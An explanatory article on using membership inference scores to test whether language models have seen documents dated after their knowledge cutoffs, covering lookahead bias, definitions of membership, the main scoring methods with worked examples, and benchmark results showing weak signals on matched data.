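# Membership inference as a check on whether a language model has seen documents dated after its cutoff

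## Knowledge cutoffs and what it means for a model to have seen a document

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of writing, called the corpus. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which the developer stops adding to the corpus. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the published cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5 as September 2024 and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 as December 2023. A document that appeared after the cutoff should be absent from all the data used to train the model, and much research depends on that being true.

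A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour on a text to guess whether that text was in the training data, so it is one way to check whether a model has seen documents dated after its cutoff. (The word "attack" comes from privacy research, where the worry is that an outsider could find out whose records went into a model.) The method gives each text a membership score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be a member (in the training data) rather than a non-member. If documents from before the cutoff score higher on average than documents from after it, people sometimes offer this score gap as evidence that the model never saw the later documents. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the scores and partly on what "cutoff" and "saw" mean.

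### Training and the cutoff

Models work on tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one, which the software converts to an integer. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) writes this as

P_θ(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

where wₙ is the next token, w₁ to wₙ₋₁ are the tokens before it, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. After "the central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage", a model with any experience of financial English puts nearly all of the probability on "point". Stop the sentence at "raised interest rates by" and the probability spreads over several amounts.

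During training, a program takes a passage from the corpus, computes the probability the model gives to each actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It then does the same with the next passage. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. Training leaves only the parameters, which include no list of documents that anyone could consult, so an outsider without access to the corpus has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it has seen a document.

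Commercial developers train language models in stages. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes three: pretraining on a huge general scrape of the internet, further training on better text of roughly textbook quality, and post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. The stages can use text of different ages, so a single published cutoff date may describe only one of them.

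That published date is the reported cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date up to which a model's behaviour shows that it has absorbed a given source, and it can differ from the reported one by years. Qian and colleagues asked several models multiple-choice questions about dated American facts: monthly inflation and other economic series, month-end share prices, and Federal Reserve decisions. Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021, although its reported cutoff is more than two years later. This could happen even if Meta kept collecting text after 2021. People go on writing about a month long after it has ended, so a corpus may hold less about its own last years, or a model may need to see figures of this kind many times before it can reproduce them. Because an effective cutoff is always relative to some source, a model could have one date for share prices and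 a later one for football results.

Asking a model what it knows is not a conclusive test. In the same study, GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but picked an option that claimed knowledge only 38% of the time. Within the period its answers showed it knew about, it was right about 75% of the facts it had said it did not know.

### Why anyone checks

Forecasting is probably the use with the most money at stake. The direct way to test whether a model can forecast is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes, but the wait can last months or years, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Researchers therefore run backtests, in which they ask about events whose outcomes are already known and score the answers at once. This works only if the outcomes were not in the training data. Otherwise the results may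 show lookahead bias, meaning that the model appears to forecast well because it was trained on the outcomes.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give an exact definition. Let Y be an outcome at time t+1, let X be the text that the forecaster has at time t, and let I be all the information available by then. The outcome splits into two parts:

Y = μ(X; I) + ε

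Here μ(X; I) is the best prediction possible from X and I, and ε is the remainder, which nobody could have predicted. A forecaster with only past information cannot be systematically right about ε, so a model whose forecasts correlate with ε is drawing on later information. Sarkar and Vafa call that correlation lookahead bias. They looked for leaked information by giving Llama 2 the text of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asking for the risks each firm would face in 2020. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the term did not exist when the calls took place.

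*DatedGPT* (2026) introduces twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and uses them to predict stock returns from news headlines. Models whose training data covered the outcome period had a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per standard deviation, which is large enough to matter to an investor.

The same worry applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If the questions and their answers are in the corpus, a high score may be weak evidence of ability. Levine and colleagues call this contamination a persistent problem that leads people to overestimate what models can do. One remedy is to write new questions from material that appeared after the cutoff, but this depends entirely on the cutoff being accurate.

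A date-limited model is trained only on text from before a chosen date. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by the researcher Owain Evans, considers dates ranging from AD 200 to 2019. Talkie's date is the end of 1930. Its makers repeat a question from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about whether a model trained up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even one later physics textbook in the corpus could invalidate that experiment.

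### Why a reported cutoff is a weak guarantee

Developers publish cutoffs to tell users the date after which a model's answers become unreliable, not to separate training data from test data for forecasting studies. Paleka and colleagues warn against treating the cutoff as a guarantee. It may cover only pretraining, while user preference data collected later adds a little information about the following months. Some developers, including Mistral, give no explicit date.

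Their main example is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a reported cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting, as one would expect from a model whose text stops in October. They then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, to state that its cutoff was November 2023. This time the model correctly answered November 15, 2023, at the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco. The meeting was not announced until November 8.

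The corpus seems to have extended into November, though the default answers did not show it. Paleka and colleagues add in a footnote that they cannot confirm this. In October, the press was already discussing a possible November visit, and the model could have produced the 15th as the most likely date. Whether OpenAI trained on text from November therefore remains open. The example does show that one line of instructions can turn a denial into a correct answer, so a denial is poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

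A model can also get later information from its prompt, without any training. Anthropic reported a cutoff of November 2024 for the model behind Claude.ai, but the service's system prompt reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Someone testing the model through Claude.ai would find that it knew about the inauguration, even if its parameters contained no information about it.

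The model's release date is a firmer bound. Nobody can train on text that does not exist yet, and most providers do not change a model's parameters after release. This is easy to confirm for an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, because the file stays the same. A model that runs only on the provider's servers requires more trust in the provider. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports on a test, repeated three times over 13 months, in which models from five providers decided whether to invest in startups. The same model under the same identifier showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. This suggests that a system can change while its name stays the same, but it is not evidence that a provider trained a model on newer text, because the test measured bias in investment decisions rather than knowledge of new events.

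Using only documents dated after a model's release leaves a shorter period to draw them from. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the reported cutoff, but they also find that developers are releasing models sooner and sooner after the cutoff, so the buffer may end around the release date anyway. Because the next model soon follows, the period that has already passed but is safely absent from the training data keeps shrinking. This is one reason for wanting a test that works on the documents themselves.

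### How to measure such a test

Suppose a researcher has eight news articles and knows that the developer trained the model on four of them. A membership inference attack gives those four (the members) scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives the other four (the non-members) 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2.

The researcher picks a threshold, say 0.55, and labels every document that scores above it a member. This correctly labels three of the four members, a true positive rate of 75%, but also mislabels one of the four non-members, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but it also lowers the true positive rate to 25%.

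The AUC, or area under the curve, does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. Here, four members and four non-members make 16 pairs. The member at 0.9 scores above all four non-members, those at 0.7 and 0.6 each score above three, and the one at 0.3 scores above one. The member therefore scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 11/16, or about 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

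A test with a decent AUC can still be useless for a particular job. An auditor might have 1,000 documents dated after a cutoff, ten of which are in the training corpus. A test with a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% would flag seven or eight of those ten, along with about 248 of the other 990. Only about 3% of the flagged documents would be members. For an auditor looking for rare leaks, the false positive rate matters far more than the AUC.

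All these figures assume that somebody can say, document by document, which texts are members. This turns out to be harder than it sounds.

### Three meanings of "the model has seen it"

Saying that a model has seen a document can mean that the document was in the training corpus. It can also mean exposure, which is when the developer trained the model on the document's words in some form, whether from the original or from copies, quotations or near-duplicates. Or it can mean recall, the model's ability to state what the document reports when asked. For a famous document all three usually hold, and then there is no need to distinguish them. In fairly ordinary cases, though, some hold and others don't.

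| Case | Document in the corpus? | Its words in the training text? | Can the model state its content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank statement, missing from the corpus but quoted in the news | No | Yes, in part | Probably |
| Preface of 1960 in a book catalogued under 1925 | Yes, under the wrong date | Yes | Perhaps |
| Report that reached the corpus only in paraphrase | No | No | Quite possibly |
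| Article that went through training once and left no usable trace | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer can leave the Federal Reserve's website out of the corpus and still train on hundreds of newspaper articles that print the key sentences of a Fed statement announcing a rate rise. The statement is then a non-member in the strict sense, but the model can very likely report the decision anyway. Later coverage also adds information that the statement never contained. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* explains that training data often holds both the original news and subsequent articles on how the market reacted, so a model can learn that a company announced a loan and also that its shares then jumped. The follow-up article compromises a test of forecasting more than the announcement does.

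A copy of a document can also carry a different date from the original. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which assembles a set of Federal Reserve documents ordered by public release, describes 28 files that held copies of meeting minutes under the date of an earlier conference call. Anyone who relied on those dates would have treated the minutes as public between three and 66 days before they came out.

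A book from 1925 might have an updated preface in a 1960 edition, an example from The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, a news article about talkie. If the catalogue dates the book to 1925, a filter for a 1930 cutoff lets it through, preface included. The corpus then contains only books catalogued as published before 1931, but some of its text was written later. Levine and colleagues list editorial introductions, footnotes and faulty dates as other ways later text can get in, and talkie does have some knowledge of the Second World War. Libraries also add text to the books they own, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that ownership stamps, catalogue identifiers and notes about donors had to be removed.

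Some builders of such models now qualify their claims. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, comes with an estimate that 0.04% to 0.38% of its bytes are known later residue, plus a residual risk beyond that. The upper figure corresponds to roughly ten million words. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a classical Chinese model, has a corpus "selected and cleaned for" an 1840 cutoff, with known exceptions, and its description expressly denies that the model has read nothing later.

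A web page can contain text written after its stated publication date. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments add later news. Paleka and colleagues found a search result with a stated publication date of January 14, 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize awarded in October 2024.

A model can also learn what a report says without training on any of its sentences. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) considers training on paraphrases that keep a text's meaning but change its wording. The same thing can happen unintentionally when a model trains on a wire story, an encyclopedia entry and a forum thread about a company's results. A low membership score for the report would then correctly indicate that the model had not trained on its text, but would mislead someone who wanted to know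 whether the model had learned the results.

Sarkar and Vafa describe an even more indirect case. A corpus could consist of financial news from before the cutoff, but only about firms that survived until some later date. The selection would carry information about which firms went bankrupt, but a check on individual documents would find none dated after the cutoff.

A model can train on a document and still be unable to answer questions about it, especially if it saw the document only once, as Ertan and colleagues note is the case for most texts in a pretraining corpus. Qian and colleagues tested three families of small date-limited models on their economic questions and found accuracy of about 27%, close to chance, for months both before and after the training cutoffs. The training corpora may well have lacked some of the exact figures, especially share prices, but it is hard to believe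 that they contained nothing about Federal Reserve decisions. Someone who tested only recall might conclude that the models had never seen any of this material.

### Membership needs a definition too

Being in the corpus, seemingly the simplest of the three meanings, still depends on when two texts count as the same, even if the whole corpus is open to inspection. The usual tool for deciding this is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which a text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with anything in the training data. If n is the full length of the text, only an exact copy counts. If n is smaller, shared word sequences count too, which brings in most near-duplicates, texts that differ from the original by a few small edits. The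 overlap length varies in practice. OpenAI's check for GPT-4 used 50 characters, and Meta's for Llama 3 used eight tokens.

To test how much the choice matters, Liu and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They took the first 50 tokens of each training document, gave the model the first 25, and recorded whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The smallest model completed about 77,000 sequences this way and the largest about 176,000. The researchers then removed these sequences from the corpus, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and repeated the test.

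When only exact copies were removed from the training data, the new model could still complete up to 40% of the sequences word for word. A model trained with the strictest filter, which deleted any passage that shared as few as five consecutive tokens with a target, could still complete about 1% of the sequences.

Liu and colleagues searched the original corpus for near-duplicates of a random sample of the surviving texts, and in every case found some that the filter had missed. As the filters tightened, the surviving text shifted from things like famous quotations to patterns such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen a copy. So most of the 40% reflects exposure that a strict definition of membership excludes. A developer who deletes a document and truthfully reports the deletion may still have a model that recites it.

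In the reverse experiment, they took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, designed to share no long run of tokens with the original, and gave existing models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families a short extra round of training on them. Under the n-gram rule, these models had still never seen the original texts. Training on texts cut into small chunks mostly failed to make the models complete the originals verbatim. Replacing about half of the tokens at random worked so well that even a model with half a billion parameters could do it, and randomly switching letters between upper and lower case generally worked too.

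An attacker would have to produce two thousand scrambled copies of one article deliberately. But Liu and colleagues point out that excerpts, and transcriptions with misspelled words and missing punctuation, resemble their transformations. They suggest that membership tests should treat a group of similar sequences, rather than a single sequence, as the unit.

For documents dated close to a cutoff, whether the model counts as having seen them can depend entirely on the definition of membership. The Federal Reserve's statements repeat whole sentences from one meeting to the next. Under an eight-token rule, a statement from well after the cutoff counts as a member because of this repeated text, even though the decision that a forecaster cares about was made after the corpus closed. An exact-copy rule counts a statement as a non-member even if a newspaper in the corpus printed it in full with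 one comma moved.

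## How membership scores are computed

A membership score depends on both the text x and the model M under test, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, write it as s(x; M). The decision is then

member if s(x; M) ≥ λ, non-member if s(x; M) < λ

where λ is the threshold. Somebody has to choose λ, usually with the help of texts whose status they already know. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-3. They took 50 books that earlier research had found ChatGPT to have memorized and 50 books that first came out in 2023, cut 100 excerpts of 512 words from each, and picked the threshold that sorted the 10,000 excerpts most accurately. Such a threshold is only as good as the match between those books and whatever the researcher tests next. The known non-members in this case were also newer than the known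 members.

A threshold set on one model can't simply be applied to another, because scores for all texts run higher on some models. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) scored financial prompts on seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters, and tested whether the scores could identify which models had a given date inside their training period. Raw scores seemed to work very well, with an AUC of up to 0.99. When they rescaled each model's scores against that model's usual range, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about what guessing would give. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the same model's scores for other texts.

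The direction of the score causes confusion because some papers define it so that members score low. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, uses the Min-K% method to argue that its test questions were largely absent from the models' training data. Its written rule labels a text as unseen if the score is above the threshold, the reverse of the rule in Shi and colleagues' original paper. If the code followed the written rule, the conclusion would be backwards. In the formulas that follow, a higher score always points towards membership.

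The choice of method depends largely on what the tester can get out of the model:

| What the tester needs | Method |
|---|---|
| Text written by the model, nothing else | N-gram coverage |
| The probability the model gives to each token of the text | Average loss, zlib, Min-K%, ReCaLL |
| The probabilities of all possible next tokens | Min-K%++ |
| Token probabilities from a second model as well | Reference model |
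| The ability to train many similar models | Likelihood-ratio attack |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use everything except the last row, which also requires substantial computing power and knowledge of how the developer trained the model. Commercial services offer less access. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) treated the OpenAI models it tested as sources of text only, although some of them returned a limited set of probabilities.

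### Average loss

The simplest score uses the quantity that training reduces. For a text of N tokens, the average loss is

L(x) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and the membership score is −L(x), the average log-probability. A token that the model was certain of has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens fall further below zero. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L(x) and puts texts in the same order, only reversed.

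Consider two texts of ten tokens each:

| Text | Log-probabilities | Average | Average of the lowest two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5, −0.6, −1.0, −1.5, −4.0, −6.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| B | −1.5 for every token | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The model gave each token of B a probability of about 22%. In A, it gave the most likely token about 90% and the least likely about 1 in 600. Average loss does not distinguish the two texts. If A's two least likely tokens belong to a person's name that is new to the model, then A is much more predictable than B apart from the name, because its other eight tokens have an average log-probability of −0.575, compared with about −1.5 for B.

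Average loss works as a test of membership if training on a text raises its probability by more than texts already differ in predictability, and they differ a lot. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, a 2020 study of OpenAI's GPT-2, found that the model gave high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 and to "I love you" repeated many times. The researchers had GPT-2 generate 200,000 passages, ranked them by perplexity, and inspected 100 of the top 1,000. Only nine were memorized. Stock phrases and legal boilerplate also raise the score, while typing errors, dialect and columns of figures lower it.

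A high loss is weak evidence that a language model has not seen a document, because the model usually trains on each document only once, and many members can keep a high loss after a single pass. It can be much stronger evidence for other models. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested a model that classifies small images. The guess "non-member" was right every time among the 1% of images with the highest loss, while the guess "member" was right only 48% of the time among the 1% with the lowest loss. The classifier had fitted its training images almost perfectly, so a badly fitted image was very unlikely to be one of them.

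### Allowing for how easy the text is

Several methods try to subtract the natural predictability of a text. The cheapest uses zlib, an ordinary file-compression program:

s(x) = −L(x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the length of the text after compression. Repetitive text compresses to almost nothing, which pushes its score down. If A compresses to 60 bytes and B to 40, A gets −0.025 and B gets −0.0375. A now looks more like a member, because the model predicted it equally well even though it was harder to compress. In the GPT-2 study, ranking the same kind of generated passages by zlib raised the number of memorized ones from nine in 100 to 59.

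The method assumes that compressed length is a fair measure of how hard the text would be to predict for a model that had never trained on it. But zlib shortens text only by finding strings that repeat within it, and has no built-in information about English. A proverb and a new sentence of the same length therefore compress about equally well, and the proverb still scores high. In the GPT-2 study, the passages selected using zlib were often common text, such as news headlines and software licences.

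The score also depends on the passage's length. If B were ten tokens longer, with the same average loss and a compressed length of 80 bytes, its score would rise from −0.0375 to about −0.019, even though the text would be no more familiar to the model. Every passage in the GPT-2 study was 256 tokens long, so length did not distort its comparisons, but it would distort a comparison of short press releases with long reports.

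A reference model gives a better measure of difficulty, since it does contain knowledge of language. The tester runs the text through this second model, R, and computes

s(x) = L(x; R) − L(x; M)

The score is high if M predicts the text unusually well compared with R. Suppose the name in text A is also new to R, so R gives its two tokens the same low probabilities as M does, but gives each of the other eight tokens a log-probability 0.3 lower than M does. R's loss on A is then 1.74, and the score is 0.24. The name's tokens add nothing to the difference in loss because both models predict them equally badly. If R predicts B exactly as M does, B scores 0.

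This works if R predicts the text about as well as M would have done without training on it. In practice, no model does this exactly. The GPT-2 study used smaller versions of GPT-2 trained on the same data, on the conjecture that a small model memorizes less. If R has also memorized the text, the comparison cancels the effect of memorization along with the effect of the text's difficulty, and Hallinan and colleagues point out that this is hard to check. M may also be better than R at computer code or French, which would raise the scores of all code or all French text. Recent events cause a similar problem. If M's training data runs a year later than R's, M can learn a new name from hundreds of other articles, and an article that mentions the name will score high even if M never trained on that article.

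Testers usually have several candidates for R, and the choice affects the result. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *RECALL* that searching for the best one takes a lot of resources and may be impossible when nobody knows which texts are members.

### The least likely tokens

Min-K% needs no second model. Shi and colleagues start from the idea that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while training on the text would have made those words less surprising. Their score ignores the easy tokens and averages the rest:

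s(x) = (1/|E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

where E is the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. They tried values of k from 10 to 50 on a model from Meta's LLaMA family, and 20 worked best. In a ten-token text, 20% is two tokens, so Min-20% gives −5.2 for A and −1.5 for B. B now looks far more like a member.

All of that difference comes from the name. The low score is correct if A is an unseen article about somebody who became famous after the cutoff. But any text that introduced this person would also score low, and an unseen article from the same week that named nobody new could get an ordinary score. An article with a rare name may also keep its two low-probability tokens even if the model trained on it once. Min-K% treats the least likely tokens as evidence that the text is unseen, but they can equally be unlikely because the text is technical, misspelled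 or about something new.

The effect of a name also depends on how long the text is. In a text of 100 tokens, Min-20% averages 20 of them. If two belong to the name, with the same values as in A, and the other 18 are at −1.5, the score is −1.87 instead of −5.2. (Repeating the name lowers the score less, because the model can predict it from its first appearance.) Shi and colleagues therefore cut their test texts to fixed lengths of 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens and reported results for each. They found that longer texts were easier to classify.

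A low probability can mean two quite different things, and Min-K%++ tries to separate them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two tokens that both have a probability of 0.2. Suppose there are ten possible next tokens. In one case the other nine share the remaining 0.8 equally, so the actual token is the model's favourite. In the other case a rival token has 0.7, and the remaining eight share 0.1. Min-K% treats the two cases identically. Min-K%++ gives each token the score

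(log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μ) / σ

where μ is the average log-probability over all the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation, weighted in the same way. The favourite token has a log-probability of −1.61 against a μ of −2.26 and a σ of 0.32, so it scores 2.0. The token with the strong rival has the same −1.61, but μ is −1.01 and σ is 1.23, and the score is −0.49. The method then averages the lowest k% of these token scores, as Min-K% does with log-probabilities.

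The reasoning behind this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who argue that a model trained to maximize the probability of its data tends to place each training example at or near a local peak, where changing any one part of the example would make it less probable. They checked this with an image-generating model by altering single pixels in its training images, and found that the original pixel was at the peak. Extending the argument to text is an analogy, because tokens don't vary continuously as pixel values do. For text, the argument becomes an assumption that a token from the training data will be more likely than most of its alternatives. *Gap-K%*, a variant from 2026, instead measures how far the actual token falls below the model's top prediction.

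Min-K%++ penalizes new names less, but not always. If hundreds of surnames are about equally likely at some point in a story, μ is low too, and an unfamiliar surname scores close to zero. After the words "Prime Minister", though, a model may put 90% on the last officeholder in its training data and spread the remaining 10% over a hundred other names. The new prime minister's name then has a probability of one in a thousand and scores −3. The more confident the model was about the previous officeholder, the more heavily news of a change is penalized. Formulaic writing, by contrast, gets high scores whether or not the model has trained on that particular text, because its tokens are usually the ones the model rates most likely.

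### Putting unseen text in front

Xie and colleagues measure how a text's probability changes when other text precedes it. They take a few documents that the model has not seen, join them into a prefix P, and compute

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x)

where LL(x) is the log-likelihood of the text on its own and LL(x | P) is its log-likelihood after the prefix. Both are negative, so a ratio above 1 means that the prefix made the text less likely. In their example, a member falls from −3 to −4, a ratio of about 1.3, while a non-member falls only from −3 to −3.3, a ratio of 1.1.

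The ReCaLL paper suggests that unfamiliar context shifts the model's predictions, which lowers the probability of a memorized text more than that of a text the model was already unsure about. The paper acknowledges that this explanation has limited theoretical support. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles in which the members are older than the non-members, ReCaLL reached an average AUC of about 0.90, compared with about 0.75 for Min-K%++. On members and non-members drawn from the same sources, ReCaLL did little better than guessing.

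The tester also needs some documents known to be non-members, which are hard to identify when non-membership is the thing being tested. Xie and colleagues suggest using documents dated after the cutoff or newly generated text. The choice of prefix makes a large difference. For 32-token texts and Pythia-12B, the AUC was 0.88 with a prefix of non-members from the test set, 0.83 with other recent Wikipedia articles, and 0.72 with material from GitHub. A prefix written by GPT-4o to imitate a mixture of members and non-members gave 0.85.

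A prefix of recent articles could produce a gap without any memorization. Suppose the prefix mentions the name in text A that was new to the model. The model can now copy the name from the prefix, so the log-probabilities of its two tokens might rise from −4.0 and −6.4 to −1.0 and −0.4. If nothing else changes, A's average rises from −1.5 to −0.6 and its ratio is 0.4, which very strongly indicates a non-member. But the ratio is this low because A and the prefix share a subject. An older article that the model had never trained on would not become more predictable in this way.

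Xie and colleagues report that a prefix made of members has no significant effect on either group, and they conclude that a prefix's effect depends on its membership. In their data, however, the members were also the older articles, so this comparison changes the prefix's age along with its membership.

Because of the division, highly predictable text can get a high ratio from a small fall. A fall from −3 to −3.3 gives a ratio of 1.1, but an equal fall from −0.5 to −0.8 gives 1.6.

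### Training models with and without the text

All of these scores try to guess how well the model would have predicted the text if it had not trained on it. With enough computing power, one can find out by experiment. The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, known as LiRA, goes as follows:

1. Train many models similar to M on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the text x and half do not.
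2. Record how well each of these models predicts x.
3. Fit one bell curve to the results from the models that trained on x, and another to the results from the models that did not.
4. Measure how well M itself predicts x, and see which curve fits that result better.

The score is the ratio of the heights of the two curves at M's result:

Λ = p(M's result | trained on x) / p(M's result | not trained on x)

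Texts A and B both have a loss of 1.5 on M. Suppose that for A, the models trained without it average 1.5 and the models trained with it average 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. M's loss is then typical of models trained without A, and Λ is about 0.14. If the averages for B are 1.6 without and 1.5 with, and the standard deviation is the same, Λ is about 7.4, which favours membership. An unusual name in A doesn't distort the result, because the test compares M's loss on A only with other models' losses on A, and the name raises those losses just as much.

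The same set of models can be used to score thousands of texts if each text appears in about half of the training samples. Another version takes less compute because it trains models only on samples without the text, then checks whether M predicts the text unusually well compared with those models. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, this version detected at most 20% fewer members than the full version at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

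LiRA assumes that the comparison models resemble M in everything except whether they trained on x. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference*, a 2024 paper, points out that the tester must therefore know M's architecture and training process well enough to repeat it, and that each comparison model takes as much compute to train as M did. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company can do this. If the comparison models are weaker than M, their losses will be higher on everything, and M will appear to have trained on texts that were not in its training data. Copies of a text can also make the result less clear, because a model trained without a newspaper article may still have trained on three reprints of it, in which case the two curves almost coincide.

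In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied LiRA at a smaller scale, training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. These conditions suit LiRA about as well as any could, yet its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained with the usual single pass through the data.

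They also found that texts seen late in training were easier to detect than texts seen early, and that longer texts were often easier to detect than shorter ones. For many texts, changing the random seed that sets the order of the training data could change whether they were classified as members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, a 2026 re-examination, accordingly recommends using LiRA to rank texts by risk, not to pick out a few certain members from a single run.

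### Working from the model's text alone

Someone who can only send prompts to a model and read the replies has none of these numbers. Hallinan and colleagues' method, n-gram coverage, tests instead whether the model can rebuild the document. They give the model the first half of a text and ask for a continuation, in the case of Wikipedia articles "as closely to verbatim as possible". They repeat this 50 or 100 times with some randomness in the output, and compare each continuation with the real second half. Their main measure is

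coverage = (tokens of the real ending that lie in a matching run of at least L tokens) / (all tokens of the real ending)

Suppose the real ending has 20 tokens, and a continuation shares one run of six tokens and another of three with it. When L is 4, only the longer run counts, so coverage is 6/20, or 0.30. Lowering L to 3 adds the shorter run and raises coverage to 9/20, or 0.45. The membership score is the highest coverage among all the continuations. Hallinan and colleagues chose the maximum because they think a model is unlikely to match the wording of an unseen text by chance, so one close match should count more than many poor ones.

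N-gram coverage did surprisingly well given how little information it uses. On WikiMIA, with the largest LLaMA model, it had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.68 for average loss and 0.70 for Min-K%. On three versions of GPT-3.5, it scored between 0.84 and 0.91 at telling famous books from books published after 2023. An earlier text-only method, which asks the model to pick the true passage from a set that also contains three paraphrases, did about as well on two of the three GPT-3.5 versions but was close to chance in nearly every other test. On text that developers had used in post-training, n-gram coverage scored 0.72 to 0.85.

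The results for newer commercial models are harder to interpret. When the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from after March 2024, the AUC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Hallinan and colleagues then built a harder set that paired an old version of each article, as the member, with a recent version, as the non-member, and the AUC fell to 0.57 and 0.55. Much of the earlier success may therefore have come from differences in subject between old and new articles. However, a revised article can also keep sentences from the old version, which would make the two hard to separate by any method.

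Hallinan and colleagues conclude that recent models such as GPT-4o have become more resistant to membership inference. Results on the harder set partly support this, since the GPT-3.5 versions scored 0.58 to 0.64, slightly higher than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On the easier set, however, the GPT-3.5 versions scored 0.65 to 0.68, well below both newer models.

N-gram coverage is based on the assumption that a model reproduces text it has trained on more readily than text it has not. However, a model can train on an article once and be unable to continue it for even five words. A service that discourages its model from reciting copyrighted text would also lower the score, even though the training data would be unchanged. Conversely, a weather report or a list of election results may be so formulaic that a model can correctly complete long stretches of it without having seen it.

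## How well the scores work when seen and unseen texts are alike

In several of the tests described so far, the members were older than the non-members, so a high AUC may partly reflect age or subject instead of training. To measure how well the scores detect training itself, researchers need members and non-members that are otherwise alike. They have run such tests on open models whose developers publish the training text, and the scores have mostly performed poorly.

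### Splitting the training text at a random point

Developers usually shuffle a corpus before training on it. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this shuffling and uses a copy of the model that its developer saved partway through the first pass over the data. Texts the model had trained on by then are the members, and texts still to come are the non-members. Because the order was random, both groups should have the same mix of dates, subjects and styles.

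They checked this with blind baselines, classifiers that guess membership from the text alone. The AUCs were between 0.490 and 0.505. They then ran six attacks, including average loss, zlib, Min-K%, Min-K%++ and ReCaLL, on five models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo family, *CheckMIABench* reports AUCs of 0.490 to 0.521. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks on this model caught 0.9% to 1.9% of the members, when guessing would catch 1%.

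Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so the AUC has a standard error of about 0.013. A true AUC of 0.52 would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. The results rule out a strong signal on ordinary pretraining text, but not a weak one.

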